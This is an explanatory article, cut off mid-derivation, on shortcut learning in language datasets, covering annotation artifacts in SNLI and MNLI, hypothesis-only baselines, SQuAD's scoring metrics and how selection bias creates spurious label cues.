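# Shortcut Learning from Annotation and Selection Bias in Language Datasets, Including Answer-Type Cues in SQuAD

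## What a shortcut is, and the two tasks where it was studied most

Shortcut learning occurs when a machine learning model scores well on a dataset by following a rule that works only on similar data. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) named the phenomenon and defined a shortcut generally as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions, such as real-world use. In language processing, these rules often exploit traces of how people built the dataset. For instance, paid writers favor certain words when they have to produce a false sentence, and a company has its own way of choosing which question pairs to include. The problem persists in newer models. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) removed all the nouns from newly written test items and found that eight large language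 models kept more of their performance on items in the style of a well-known dataset than on items without its telltale wording.

Much of the evidence comes from two tasks, natural language inference and extractive question answering.

### The two tasks

In natural language inference (NLI), a system receives a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. The third label usually goes by the name "neutral". Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, introduced the Stanford corpus, SNLI, with 570,152 such pairs. About 2,500 crowdworkers read photo captions, without seeing the photos, and wrote one new sentence for each label. The instructions showed them how, with the caption "Two dogs are running through a field" as the premise:

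| Hypothesis | Label | Why |
|---|---|---|
| There are animals outdoors. | Entailment | Dogs are animals and a field is outdoors |
| Some puppies are running to catch a stick. | Neutral | The caption mentions neither puppies nor a stick |
| The pets are sitting on a couch. | Contradiction | The dogs cannot run and sit at once |

The labels depend on the convention that both sentences describe the same scene. "A boat sank in the Pacific" and "A boat sank in the Atlantic" contradict each other only if they refer to the same boat. That assumption is natural for captions of single photographs, which is one reason Bowman and colleagues used them. A later dataset, MultiNLI (MNLI), applies the three labels to text from many genres.

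In extractive question answering, a system is given a passage and a question and must answer with a span, an unbroken run of words from the passage. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) introduced the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, which has 107,785 questions that crowdworkers wrote about paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles. One passage defines precipitation as "any product of the condensation of atmospheric water vapor that falls under gravity". The question is "What causes precipitation to fall?" and the answer is "gravity". A human reader finds the sentence, understands that "under" indicates a cause rather than a place, and picks out the word.

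SQuAD has two scores, and both ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Exact match is the share of answers identical to a reference answer. F1 is the average word overlap with the reference. For a single answer, let $P$ be the share of the predicted words that occur in the reference and $R$ the share of the reference words that occur in the prediction. Then

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

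Suppose the reference is "movement of the monsoon trough" and the system returns "monsoon trough". Scoring ignores articles, so the reference has four words. Both predicted words are among them, so $P = 2/2 = 1$, $R = 2/4 = 0.5$ and $F_1 = 1/1.5 \approx 0.67$. Exact match is 0. Each test question has at least three reference answers from different people, and the system's best score among them counts. People scored 77.0% exact match and 86.8% F1 on the test set, and their mismatches were mostly disagreements about where an answer starts or ends. F1 also gives partial credit to some wrong answers. If the right answer is "19 October 1512", the answer "12 October 1512" matches two words out of three and gets an F1 of 0.67.

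### What a random test split cannot show

Researchers usually set part of a collection aside before training and test the model on that part. Rajpurkar and colleagues divided their articles at random, with 80% for training and 10% each for development and final testing. Bowman and colleagues kept each photo caption within a single part. These precautions stop a model from scoring by remembering a passage or caption from training. The model can still score by using patterns that run through the whole collection, because annotators followed the same instructions for every part.

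Geirhos and colleagues show the consequence in a toy problem, where they trained a small neural network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this problem: go by shape, go by location, or count white pixels, since the moons are smaller. Test pictures from the same generator follow the same pattern, so all three rules work on them too. The network had learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the experimenters broke the link between shape and location.

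If two rules give the same output on all but a share $\varepsilon$ of the inputs from some distribution, their accuracies on that distribution can differ by at most $\varepsilon$. For example, if a crude rule agreed with careful reasoning on 97 of every 100 sentence pairs, a random test set could separate the two by at most three points, and if they always agreed, it could not separate them at all. Training has the same limit because it rewards correct outputs on examples from that distribution, and a shortcut gets the same reward as the intended solution wherever their outputs match.

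Testing on a random split catches overfitting, where a rule fits the training examples but fails on new ones from the same source. It doesn't catch a shortcut, which works on in-distribution data (from the same source as the training data) but fails on out-of-distribution data (the same task, but from another source). Only the intended solution should work on both. Which solution is intended depends on what people want from the task. For example, the star and moon pictures don't themselves show that shape is the intended feature.

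*Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (Du, He and colleagues, 2022) cites a drop of more than 20% in accuracy for BERT, a widely used pretrained language model, between in-distribution and out-of-distribution tests of language understanding. This drop alone does not measure shortcut learning, since data from another source may simply be harder. Stronger evidence comes from test sets balanced so that one specific regularity no longer predicts the answer.

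### Cues belong to data, shortcuts to models

A cue is a feature of the input that predicts the answer in a particular dataset. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a cue, works on data like the training set, and fails where the cue no longer predicts the answer. Counting how often a feature occurs with each answer is enough to find a cue, but showing that a model has learned a shortcut requires experiments on the trained model.

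Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, did both for MNLI. In the data, they looked for attributes $a$ that change the probability of a label $y$, so that $P(y \mid a) \neq P(y)$. For example, the odds of contradiction are 2.86 times as high for pairs with the word "never" as for pairs without it. To test the trained classifier, they had a language model rewrite examples to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label the same. If the classifier's probability for the associated label then fell reliably, they concluded that it had been using the pattern.

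BERT used nine of the ten cues that passed the statistical filters. RoBERTa, a model of similar design with a different pretraining recipe, used six. Three cues for contradiction affected BERT but not RoBERTa, although both had trained on the same data. Neither model used the cue that combines "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, even though its odds ratio was 10.01, far above that of "never" alone. A dataset can therefore contain a strong cue that the models trained on it do not use, though two architectures are a small sample and another model might use it.

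The same caution applies to a popular diagnostic, the partial-input baseline, which is a model given only part of the input, such as the hypothesis without the premise. A high score shows that this part contains cues, but not whether a model given the whole input relies on them. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this on SNLI. They picked examples that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model already got right, then rewrote the premise by hand so that the correct label changed while the hypothesis stayed the same. A model that used only the hypothesis would repeat its old answer and be wrong. RoBERTa, trained on ordinary SNLI, did use the premise, though unevenly. It gave the new correct label in 76% to 90% of cases for five of the six possible label changes, but in only 42% for the change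 from neutral to entailment.

Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, found more mixed results with a test that was easier to run, which they applied to more datasets. They swapped the premise for one from a random other example, which almost always makes the correct label neutral, and counted how often a model that had answered entailment or contradiction changed its answer. Twelve models trained on MNLI did so in 47% to 82% of cases. On SQuAD 2.0, a later version of SQuAD that includes unanswerable questions, the range was 98% to 99.5%, even though partial inputs were strongly predictive there too. A model that passes this test uses both parts of the input, but it may use them crudely. As Elazar and colleagues acknowledge, a model that only checks whether two texts share words would also change its answer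 when the texts no longer match.

Not every predictive feature is a problem, either. Words of praise predict a positive label in a collection of film reviews because praise is what the task is about. Benjamin Heinzerling, in The Gradient's *NLP's Clever Hans Moment has Arrived*, puts the difference in terms of purpose: a strong learner ought to pick up patterns that match the goal of the task, and trouble starts with the patterns that do not. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) offers a formal version. It splits the input into a core part and a spurious part. During training the spurious part adds information about the answer,

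$$P(y \mid \text{core}, \text{spurious}) \neq P(y \mid \text{core}),$$

and in deployment the two sides are equal, so it adds nothing. Shortcut learning is then a predictor's reliance on the spurious part. On this definition whether a feature is spurious depends on where people mean to use the model, which is a fact about them as much as about the data.

Researchers have not agreed on a single formal definition of a shortcut. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, distinguish three views of what makes a feature a shortcut: relying on it fails when the data change (the view of Geirhos and colleagues), it does not cause the label (the causal view), or tiny changes to the input disrupt it (the robustness view). They propose instead to compare features by the errors a model makes where the features conflict. They prove that,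 under this definition, any classifier that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong has a shortcut feature, provided a fully correct feature exists. That seems too broad for the study of datasets, where the interesting errors are those that a cue in the data explains. Failure on new data is the easiest definition to test, and most experiments on language datasets rely on it.

### Two sources of cues, and the word "bias"

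Concern about such regularities took hold earlier in computer vision. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) trained a classifier to identify which of twelve image collections a photograph came from. It got 39% right, where chance would give 8%, even though the makers of most of these collections had wanted them to be as varied as possible. Its accuracy showed no sign of levelling off with more training data. With only pictures of cars, from five collections, it still scored 61%, against a chance level of 20%.

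Torralba and Efros also measured how much worse classifiers do on pictures from other collections. Classifiers that looked for cars had an average precision of 53.4% when training and test pictures came from the same collection, and 27.5% on average when the test pictures came from other collections. Average precision measures how well a classifier ranks pictures with cars above the rest. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024) repeated the test of guessing which collection a picture came from, using larger and more diverse collections. It also raised a concern that was less prominent in 2011, that more capable models may exploit the remaining bias better and so undo the gains from cleaner data.

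Selection bias, one of the causes that Torralba and Efros suggested, also applies to text. It means cues created by which examples people sampled, paired, kept or discarded. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Selection Bias Explorations and Debias Methods for Natural Language Sentence Matching Datasets*, found such cues in a dataset from the website Quora, where the task is to decide whether two questions are duplicates. A pair is probably a duplicate if both questions occur many times in the dataset, and probably not if one occurs often and the other rarely. These counts result from how someone assembled the pairs, not from what the questions mean.

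Language datasets have a further source of cues because people often write the examples. Annotation bias means cues created by the way annotators write or label examples, and these cues are called annotation artifacts. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) gives an SNLI premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks. The worker who had to contradict it wrote that she "is not taking money for any of her sticks". Adding "not" is a quick way to make a sentence false, and enough workers do it that negation becomes a cue for contradiction.

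In both terms, "bias" is meant statistically. It means that a dataset departs from the task it is supposed to represent, and does not imply prejudice against a social group. Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro (2020), in *Beyond Leaderboards*, surveyed 69 papers on weaknesses in inference and reading-comprehension data and deliberately left research on fairness to other surveys. They also note that crowdsourced inference datasets contain gender and racial stereotypes. A stereotype that helps to predict the label is also a cue, so the two subjects sometimes overlap.

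## How annotators' wording gives away the label

Many of SNLI's annotation artifacts come from the three sentences its workers had to write for each photo caption: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one definitely false. The dataset therefore has almost equal numbers of entailed, neutral and contradictory hypotheses, and a classifier that always gives the same answer is right about 34% of the time. A classifier that sees only the hypotheses can't do much better unless the three kinds of sentence are worded differently.

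Bowman and colleagues' instructions linked to a page of guidance that warned workers against reusing one sentence for many captions, which a few had done. The page set no minimum length, and most workers wrote about as little as the task allowed. Hypotheses average 8.3 tokens (words and punctuation marks), compared with 14.1 for the captions.

### One habit for each instruction

*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan et al.) shows what annotators tend to write in response to the three requests. The full caption about the bamboo seller is "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock."

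| Request | What the worker wrote | How it differs from the caption |
|---|---|---|
| Definitely true | There are at least three people on a loading dock. | Less specific |
| Might be true | A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family. | Adds a purpose |
| Definitely false | A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks. | Negates part of it |

Each sentence is a good answer to its request, and each label is correct. The wording gives away the label only because thousands of workers answer the same three requests in the same few ways.

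The safest way to write something definitely true is to say less than the caption does, so workers changed a dog to an "animal", a guitar to an "instrument" and a beach to "outdoors". They also replaced exact numbers with "some" or "at least" and left out people's gender. Some just deleted words, and 8.8% of entailed hypotheses contain only words from the caption, compared with 0.2% of the others.

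A neutral hypothesis, one that might be true, has to add a plausible detail that the caption leaves open. Purposes and causes work well, as do adjectives such as "tall" and "sad" or superlatives such as "favorite". These additions make neutral hypotheses longer, so length alone is a cue. The median neutral hypothesis has nine tokens, while 60% of entailed ones have seven or fewer. Half of all hypotheses with twelve or more tokens are neutral.

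Besides negating the caption, workers made sentences definitely false by naming an activity that rules out what the people in the photo are doing. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) lists the ten most frequent words that strongly indicate contradiction. Three are forms of "sleep" or "asleep", which rule out most other activities, and four express absence ("Nobody", "no", "alone", "empty"). Another is "cat", probably because many of the photos show dogs.

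Some of these words may have come from the instructions. In the worked example, about two dogs running through a field, the entailed sentence calls the dogs "animals", places them "outdoors" and omits their number, while the neutral sentence adds "to catch a stick". Gururangan and colleagues think the example primed the workers. That is plausible, but a proper test would require collecting a second dataset with a different example.

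The same three habits show up in pairs of adjacent words. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reports that every SNLI hypothesis containing "nobody is" was a contradiction. "A human" and "is outside" pointed to entailment, while "going to" and "waiting for" pointed to neutral.

### How strongly a word points to a label

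Gururangan and colleagues ranked words by pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word $w$ and a label $c$ occur together with how often they would if they were independent:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w,c)=\log\frac{p(w,c)}{p(w)\,p(c)}=\log\frac{p(c\mid w)}{p(c)}.$$

The second form compares the label's share among hypotheses that contain the word with its share among all hypotheses. A PMI of zero means the word carries no information about that label.

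Take "outdoors". According to Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *HypoNLI*, 78.8% of the SNLI training hypotheses that contain it are entailments. Entailments make up 33.4% of the training set as a whole. With logarithms to base 2,

$$\mathrm{PMI}(\text{outdoors},\text{entailment})=\log_2\frac{0.788}{0.334}\approx 1.24 \text{ bits}.$$

With three equally common labels, the maximum is $\log_2 3\approx 1.58$ bits, which a word reaches if it occurs with only one label. "Nobody" at the start of a hypothesis almost reaches it, because 99.7% of hypotheses that start with it are contradictions.

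A word that occurs five times, always in entailments, would also reach the maximum PMI, perhaps by luck. To keep such words off the list, Gururangan and colleagues added 100 to the count of each word with each label. The rare word's adjusted count is then 105 for entailment out of 305 in total, or 34%, and its PMI falls almost to zero, while the PMI of a word with thousands of occurrences hardly changes.

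Even the words with the highest PMI occur in few hypotheses, so each contributes little to a classifier's total score. Liu and colleagues looked for word patterns with gaps and found that 95.9% of hypotheses with "A", any two words, and then "outdoors" and a full stop are entailments, well above the figure for "outdoors" alone. A classifier that used only the presence of telltale single words labeled 60.2% of the SNLI test set correctly. Using patterns of up to three words raised this to 64.4%.

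### Predicting the label without the premise

Three papers in 2018 reported training ordinary text classifiers on hypotheses alone. Gururangan and colleagues used fastText, an off-the-shelf program that classifies a text by the words and word pairs it contains. Poliak and colleagues used InferSent, a neural network for NLI, with the part that processes the premise removed. Tsuchiya (2018), in *Performance Impact Caused by Hidden Bias of Training Data*, used the simplest method of the three, Naive Bayes, on SNLI and the older SICK dataset. The last column gives the majority baseline, the score for always choosing the most common label.

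| Experiment | Dataset | Hypothesis only | Majority baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gururangan and colleagues | SNLI | 67.0% | 34.3% |
| | MNLI, genres seen in training | 53.9% | 35.4% |
| | MNLI, new genres | 52.3% | 35.2% |
| Poliak and colleagues | SNLI | 69.0% | 34.3% |
| | MNLI, genres seen in training | 55.5% | 35.5% |
| | MNLI, new genres | 55.2% | 35.2% |
| Tsuchiya | SNLI | 63.3% | 34.3% |
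| | SICK | 56.7% | 56.7% |

Naive Bayes shows how little a classifier needs. It treats the words $x_1,\dots,x_n$ of a hypothesis as independent clues and picks the label $y$ with the largest value of $P(y)\prod_i P(x_i\mid y)$. Taking logarithms and dropping terms that are the same for every label turns this into

$$\log P(y)+\sum_i \mathrm{PMI}(x_i,y).$$

The classifier ignores word order and adds up how strongly each word is associated with each label. This is enough to label almost two thirds of SNLI's test hypotheses correctly.

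Naive Bayes recognized 68% of the entailed hypotheses and 61% each of the neutral and contradictory ones, even though contradictions contain the plainest cue words. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) trains an NLI model against a hypothesis-only model, whose average confidence was highest for contradiction, at 0.84, compared with 0.62 for neutral and 0.58 for entailment. The two findings are compatible if words like "nobody" almost always signal contradiction but are missing from many contradictions, while most entailments contain vaguer wording.

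Tsuchiya compared SNLI with SICK, which starts from the same collection of photo captions and has a similar vocabulary. People wrote SNLI's hypotheses, whereas SICK's makers derived its sentences from existing ones with handwritten rules. On SICK, Naive Bayes predicted "neutral" almost every time and did no better than the majority baseline. Tsuchiya suggests that how the sentences were composed explains the difference from SNLI. However, SICK has only 4,500 training pairs against SNLI's 549,367, and 57% of its test pairs are neutral, so a weak cue would be harder to learn there and would improve accuracy less.

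Poliak and colleagues tested a hypothesis-only model on more datasets, ten in all, which they grouped by how the data was made. Workers wrote the hypotheses in SNLI and MNLI. In five others, workers only judged pairs produced some other way. The remaining three were converted automatically from datasets built for other tasks. The model beat the majority baseline on six of the ten, by 35 points on SNLI and 20 on MNLI. On the five judged datasets, it showed no gain on three and gained five to seven points on the other two.

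One of the converted datasets is an exception to this pattern, since a hypothesis-only model scored 86.6% on it against a majority baseline of 65.4%. Its hypotheses state properties of things that a sentence mentions, such as whether they are sentient. A reader can tell that "experts" are sentient and a "campaign" is not without seeing the sentence. In another converted dataset, automatic word replacement left some hypotheses ungrammatical, and those were mostly the ones that did not follow from the premise. Of 50 hypotheses that the model correctly labeled as entailed, 88% were grammatical, compared with 20% of 50 that it correctly labeled as not entailed. A high hypothesis-only score can therefore come from general knowledge or from a program's mistakes as well as from annotators' habits. For SNLI, the word lists suggest that annotators' habits are the main cause, because the presence of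 "sleeping" or "Nobody" in a sentence doesn't indicate whether it is true in general.

### Easy and hard test items

These classifiers can also split a test set into easy and hard items. Gururangan and colleagues called an item easy if fastText got it right from the hypothesis alone, and hard if it did not. They then trained three of the best NLI models of the time on premises and hypotheses together, and scored them on each part. Tsuchiya did the same with Naive Bayes and two simpler neural networks. Liu and colleagues later ran pretrained models on the hard items from Gururangan and colleagues. They also built a stricter split, in which an item is hard if it contains telltale patterns that all point to a wrong label, and easy if they all point to the right one.

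| Model, trained on SNLI | Split based on | All | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIIN, the best of the three in 2018 | fastText | 86.5% | 93.4% | 72.7% |
| Recurrent network | Naive Bayes | 81.4% | 90.1% | 65.6% |
| BERT | Telltale patterns | 90.5% | 98.2% | 71.2% |
| RoBERTa | Telltale patterns | 91.7% | 98.9% | 75.8% |

In one item from the stricter hard set, the premise describes a bare-chested man fitting his head and arm into a toilet seat ring. The entailed hypothesis calls him "a gentleman with no chest hair" who wrangles "his way" through the seat. In the training data, "no" is associated with contradiction and "his way" with neutral. On the fastText split's hard items, BERT scored 80.3% and RoBERTa 82.7%, so better models had narrowed but not closed the gap there.

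Gururangan and colleagues concluded that such models rely heavily on artifacts. The gap is consistent with that, but part of it may have another cause. A split based on a classifier's mistakes also collects oddly worded items and items with doubtful labels, which would be harder for any model. SNLI has some doubtful labels. When Bowman and colleagues had four more people label about a tenth of the pairs, individual labels matched the final one 89% of the time. The stricter split is less open to this objection because it is based on an item's words, but a hypothesis whose patterns all mislead may still be unusual in other ways.

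Deleting the easy items from the training data would not remove the cues. If all contradictions containing "no" were deleted, the remaining hypotheses with "no" would be neutral or entailed, so the word would become a cue for those labels. Deletion would also remove useful examples, such as those that teach the model that a dog is an animal. Gururangan and colleagues stress that no single example is wrong. The problem is how often certain words appear with each label.

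### Personal styles and shared habits

Cues could come from a few prolific workers with their own styles or from habits that most workers share. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, looked for personal styles in MNLI and in two multiple-choice question sets, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. A small group of workers wrote most of each question set, and one person wrote 24% of OpenBookQA.

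Adding an identifier for the writer to each example raised BERT's accuracy from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI. The 1.7-point gain on CommonsenseQA could be chance. BERT could also often predict who had written an example. Its F1 scores were between 0.76 and 0.91 for the five most productive CommonsenseQA writers, but below 0.5 for the top five MNLI writers.

Geva and colleagues trained models on examples from some writers and tested them on examples from others. On OpenBookQA, accuracy fell in all five trials with groups of new writers, by 12 to 23 points compared with random splits of the same size. On the other two datasets, accuracy rose in some trials and fell in others, and the largest drop on MNLI was about five points. To check whether the new writers had written harder questions, the researchers moved 10% to 30% of one writer's examples into the training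 data, keeping its size constant. This should have made little difference if the questions were inherently hard, but accuracy on the writer's remaining examples rose by 10 to 20 points on both question-answering datasets, while hardly changing on MNLI.

MNLI, the only NLI dataset of the three, has 380 writers and over 400,000 examples. Personal style seems to matter little there, yet many labels can still be predicted from the hypothesis alone. The most likely explanation is that many workers share the same wording habits because they all had the same task. Geva and colleagues recommend that different people write the training and test examples. That would reveal a model's reliance on personal style but not on shared habits, which would appear in both sets.

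Laziness is an obvious candidate for a shared cause. In *Cascading Biases*, Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar (2022) had 73 workers write 1,225 multiple-choice questions about Wikipedia passages and recorded their working time and keystrokes. They used these records and the finished questions to measure signs of low effort in each worker, such as spending little time, copying text from the passage, taking the answer from its first or last sentence, and habitually entering the correct option first. They also gave 49 of the workers cognitive reflection tests, which are puzzles where the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. Workers with more signs of low effort tended to do worse on the puzzles, which suggests that the signs reflect a general tendency to take the easy way.

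Questions by these workers were easier for crude models, such as one that relies on word overlap or one that never sees the passage, and were less useful for training. When workers were ranked by a measure that combined all the signs, a model trained on questions from the top third got 83.4% of the remaining questions right, compared with 86.9% for a model trained on the same number of questions from randomly chosen workers. Training on the top third lowered the score for six of the seven measures and made almost no difference for the seventh.

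The evidence is correlational and comes from one small collection of reading questions, so it applies to NLI only by analogy. Malaviya and colleagues also say they can't establish whether a worker was using a particular mental strategy. Neither the length of the passage nor the number of questions a worker had already written predicted the signs of low effort, so it is unclear what a dataset's makers could change to prevent low effort.

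### Hypotheses written by language models

If annotators' wording gave away the label only because they were tired or hurried, having language models write the hypotheses should reduce the problem. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting and Poliak (2024) gave SNLI's original instructions to four language models and had each write hypotheses for a third of SNLI's training captions. They checked 300 pairs from each model by hand and discarded PaLM 2 because they agreed with only 77% of its labels. They agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels, slightly more than for SNLI itself (92.7%).

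GPT-4's hypotheses nevertheless gave away their labels more than anyone else's. A BERT classifier that saw only hypotheses, trained and tested on the same writer's work, got the following share right:

| Writer of the hypotheses | Accuracy without the premise |
|---|---|
| SNLI's workers | 72% |
| Mistral 7b | 86% |
| Llama-2 70b | 91% |
| GPT-4 | 96% |

Repetition explains much of the difference. "Swimming in a pool" occurs in more than 10,000 of GPT-4's contradictions, and Proebsting and Poliak's counts imply that about a third of its contradictions contain "swimming". In an SNLI sample of the same size, the most frequent strong cue word for contradiction is "sleeping", which occurs in only about 3% of contradictions. The thousands of workers who wrote SNLI share habits, but their wording still varies more than a single model's.

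The models' hypotheses give away their labels with wording similar to the workers'. Entailed hypotheses mention a "person" or "individuals" who are "outdoors". Neutral ones add feelings, intentions and relationships with words like "enjoying", "trying" and "friends". A hypothesis-only classifier trained on SNLI correctly labeled 88% of GPT-4's hypotheses, compared with 72% of SNLI's. SNLI may have been in GPT-4's training data. GPT-4's hypotheses share few words with SNLI's for the same captions, which rules out wholesale copying but not imitation of SNLI's style. Proebsting and Poliak had hoped to check for SNLI in the training data by including models whose data is public, but those models could not write accurate entailments.

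Some of the words that give away the label come from the instructions. In GPT-4's data, "there" at the start of a sentence points to entailment, as in the worked example "There are animals outdoors." *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) notes that it does not do so in SNLI. In Mistral's data, "couch" points to contradiction, and the worked example of a false caption puts the pets on a couch. In SNLI, 81% of hypotheses with "couch" are also contradictions. This gives some support to the idea that the example primed the human workers too, although mentioning a couch is also an easy way to contradict a photo of a field.

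All of these models date from 2023, and nobody filtered their output. Newer models may write with more variety. But the experiment shows that correct labels don't guarantee wording free of cues, because GPT-4's examples were correctly labeled more often than the workers' but also gave away the label more.

### What a hypothesis-only score proves

A high hypothesis-only score shows that the hypotheses contain cues to the label. It doesn't show that models given both sentences ignore the premise, and a low score doesn't show that a dataset is free of shortcuts, though people often draw both conclusions.

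Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, refuted the inference from a low score by construction. They put one meaningless code word into each premise and another into each hypothesis. The two words together determined the label:

| | B in the hypothesis | D in the hypothesis | F in the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A in the premise** | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
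| **C in the premise** | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| **E in the premise** | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Every row and every column contains each label once, so a single code word doesn't help predict the label. If the dataset consists of just these nine combinations, a model given only the premise or only the hypothesis performs at chance, while a model given both can look up the label and score 100% without any inference.

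Real data contain weaker versions of this. Feng and colleagues gave a hypothesis-only BERT classifier for SNLI one extra word, the last noun of the premise. Its accuracy rose from 70.1% to 74.6%, so it solved 15% of the items it had previously gotten wrong ($4.5/29.9$). In one of them, the premise describes a boy smiling at the camera, the hypothesis says that he is crying, and the added word was "camera". A person given only "camera" and "crying" would have no firm grounds for an answer, but the training data include similar pairs, labeled contradiction, in which someone faces a camera and the hypothesis has a child crying. The model is still guessing from two words, though one could argue that it learned something true, since people do tend to smile for cameras. A hypothesis-only test does not detect this shortcut.

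SICK may be another example. Tsuchiya found nothing there with a baseline model, but Gururangan and colleagues cite earlier work in which negation strongly predicted SICK's labels, as did the overlap between the two sentences, which can't be measured from either sentence alone.

Dataset makers still treat low scores as proof that their data are sound. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, reports that two large language models reached an F1 of only 21% to 29% without the premise, below a random baseline of 33.3%, and concludes that the data are robust against simple artifacts. Feng and colleagues' objection applies, and the models may also not have been trained for the test. The standard procedure trains a new model on the hypotheses so that it can learn whatever cues they contain. Both models here are general instruction-following systems, and if they had no such training,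 the sensible answer to a missing premise would be "neutral". Always answering "neutral" scores 16.7% when F1 is averaged over three equally common labels, so scores of 21% to 29% could mean only that the models mostly gave that answer.

Some early evidence supported the inference that a high-scoring model ignores the premise. Tsuchiya took two neural networks trained on complete SNLI pairs and, at test time, replaced every word of the premise with a symbol for an unknown word. The networks still got 66.0% and 56.7% of the easy items right, but only about a third of the hard ones. Tsuchiya concluded that on easy items the networks were predicting labels from hypotheses rather than recognizing entailment.

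Elazar and colleagues explain that this kind of test is hard to interpret because a network that was never trained on blank premises may do anything when given one, so its behavior there doesn't show how it handles a normal premise. It may well rely on the hypothesis only because it has no other input. Srikanth and Rudinger compare the situation to that of a student who learns from exercises that allow cheating. The student has to cheat if a teacher removes the part of each exercise that matters, but may still learn to solve the exercises properly when given them whole.

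Their own test used rewritten premises but kept the input normal. Averaged over all six kinds of label change, RoBERTa was right 73% of the time, compared with 91% on the ordinary test set. A word-counting model that saw both sentences labeled only 16% of the rewritten items correctly, so simple word cues in the new premises can't explain RoBERTa's success. The 18-point drop suggests that the hypothesis still pulled some predictions toward the old label, though the rewritten items may also be harder. In some cases RoBERTa was confident in the original label before the edit and stayed confident in it after the edit made it wrong.

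Srikanth and Rudinger found a similar result in a related task, where the model decides whether a new sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely. The model was right on about three quarters of the rewritten items. They describe partial-input baselines as "agnostic warning signs" that a model may be neglecting the premise.

The reliability of this warning depends on the dataset. Elazar and colleagues compared partial-input scores with how often full-input models changed their answers when the premise or passage was swapped for another. Where the partial-input model beat the majority baseline by less than ten points, full-input models nearly always changed their answers. On MNLI, the margin was 20 to 30 points and they did so much less often. On three reading-comprehension datasets with strong question-only baselines, the margin was 32 to 71 points, yet models changed their answers more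 than 95% of the time. A low margin was therefore fairly good evidence that models were not ignoring the premise or passage, though it did not rule out other shortcuts. A high margin did not show whether they were ignoring it.

How a model learns the task also matters. Given only instructions, GPT-3 changed its answer in 92.9% of MNLI swaps. With nine worked examples in its prompt, three for each label, it changed its answer in only 62.0%. The examples generally raised its accuracy on the ordinary test, so the drop was not visible in that score. Elazar and colleagues suspect that GPT-3 had memorized some of the benchmark data. Flan-T5-XL, which had already been trained on many tasks with instructions, changed its answer in more than 98% of swaps both with and without examples.

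Swapping or rewriting the premise shows whether a model responds to it, but not which cues the model follows. Testing that requires changing a cue while keeping the correct answer the same, as Ravuru and Srivastava did in their experiments on MNLI. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) applies the idea to language models that judge where an AI agent's work went wrong. It edits the record of the agent's steps to move a cue without moving the error.

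## How the choice of examples creates cues

A dataset can contain strong cues even if every sentence in it is ordinary and every label is correct. The choice of examples can make a feature correlate with the label in the dataset even though the two are unrelated everywhere else.

### How sampling links unrelated things

Suppose a website has 10,000 pairs of questions, and 20% of them are duplicates (two questions with the same meaning). In half of the pairs, both questions are popular, and these pairs are no more likely to be duplicates than the rest. A researcher builds a dataset with equal numbers of duplicates and non-duplicates, taking the duplicates mostly from popular questions and the non-duplicates mostly from obscure ones.

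| Kind of pair | On the website | Chance of inclusion | In the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate, popular | 1,000 | 80% | 800 |
| Duplicate, not popular | 1,000 | 20% | 200 |
| Not a duplicate, popular | 4,000 | 5% | 200 |
| Not a duplicate, not popular | 4,000 | 20% | 800 |

In the dataset, 80% of popular pairs are duplicates, compared with 20% of the others. The correlation between popularity and the label was zero on the website and is now

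$$\frac{800\cdot 800-200\cdot 200}{1000\cdot 1000}=0.6.$$

The rule "popular pairs are duplicates" gets 80% of the dataset right, but only 50% of the website's pairs.

Bayes' rule gives the general result. Let $y$ be the label, $c$ the value of the cue and $I$ the event that an example is included. Because label and cue are independent in the population, $P(y\mid c)=P(y)$, and so

$$P(y\mid c,I)=\frac{P(I\mid y,c)\,P(y)}{\sum_{y'}P(I\mid y',c)\,P(y')}.$$

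For popular duplicates this is $0.8\cdot 0.2/(0.8\cdot 0.2+0.05\cdot 0.8)=0.8$. Dividing the formula for one label by the formula for the other gives the odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{dup}\mid c,I)}{P(\text{non}\mid c,I)}=\frac{P(I\mid \text{dup},c)}{P(I\mid \text{non},c)}\cdot\frac{P(\text{dup})}{P(\text{non})}.$$

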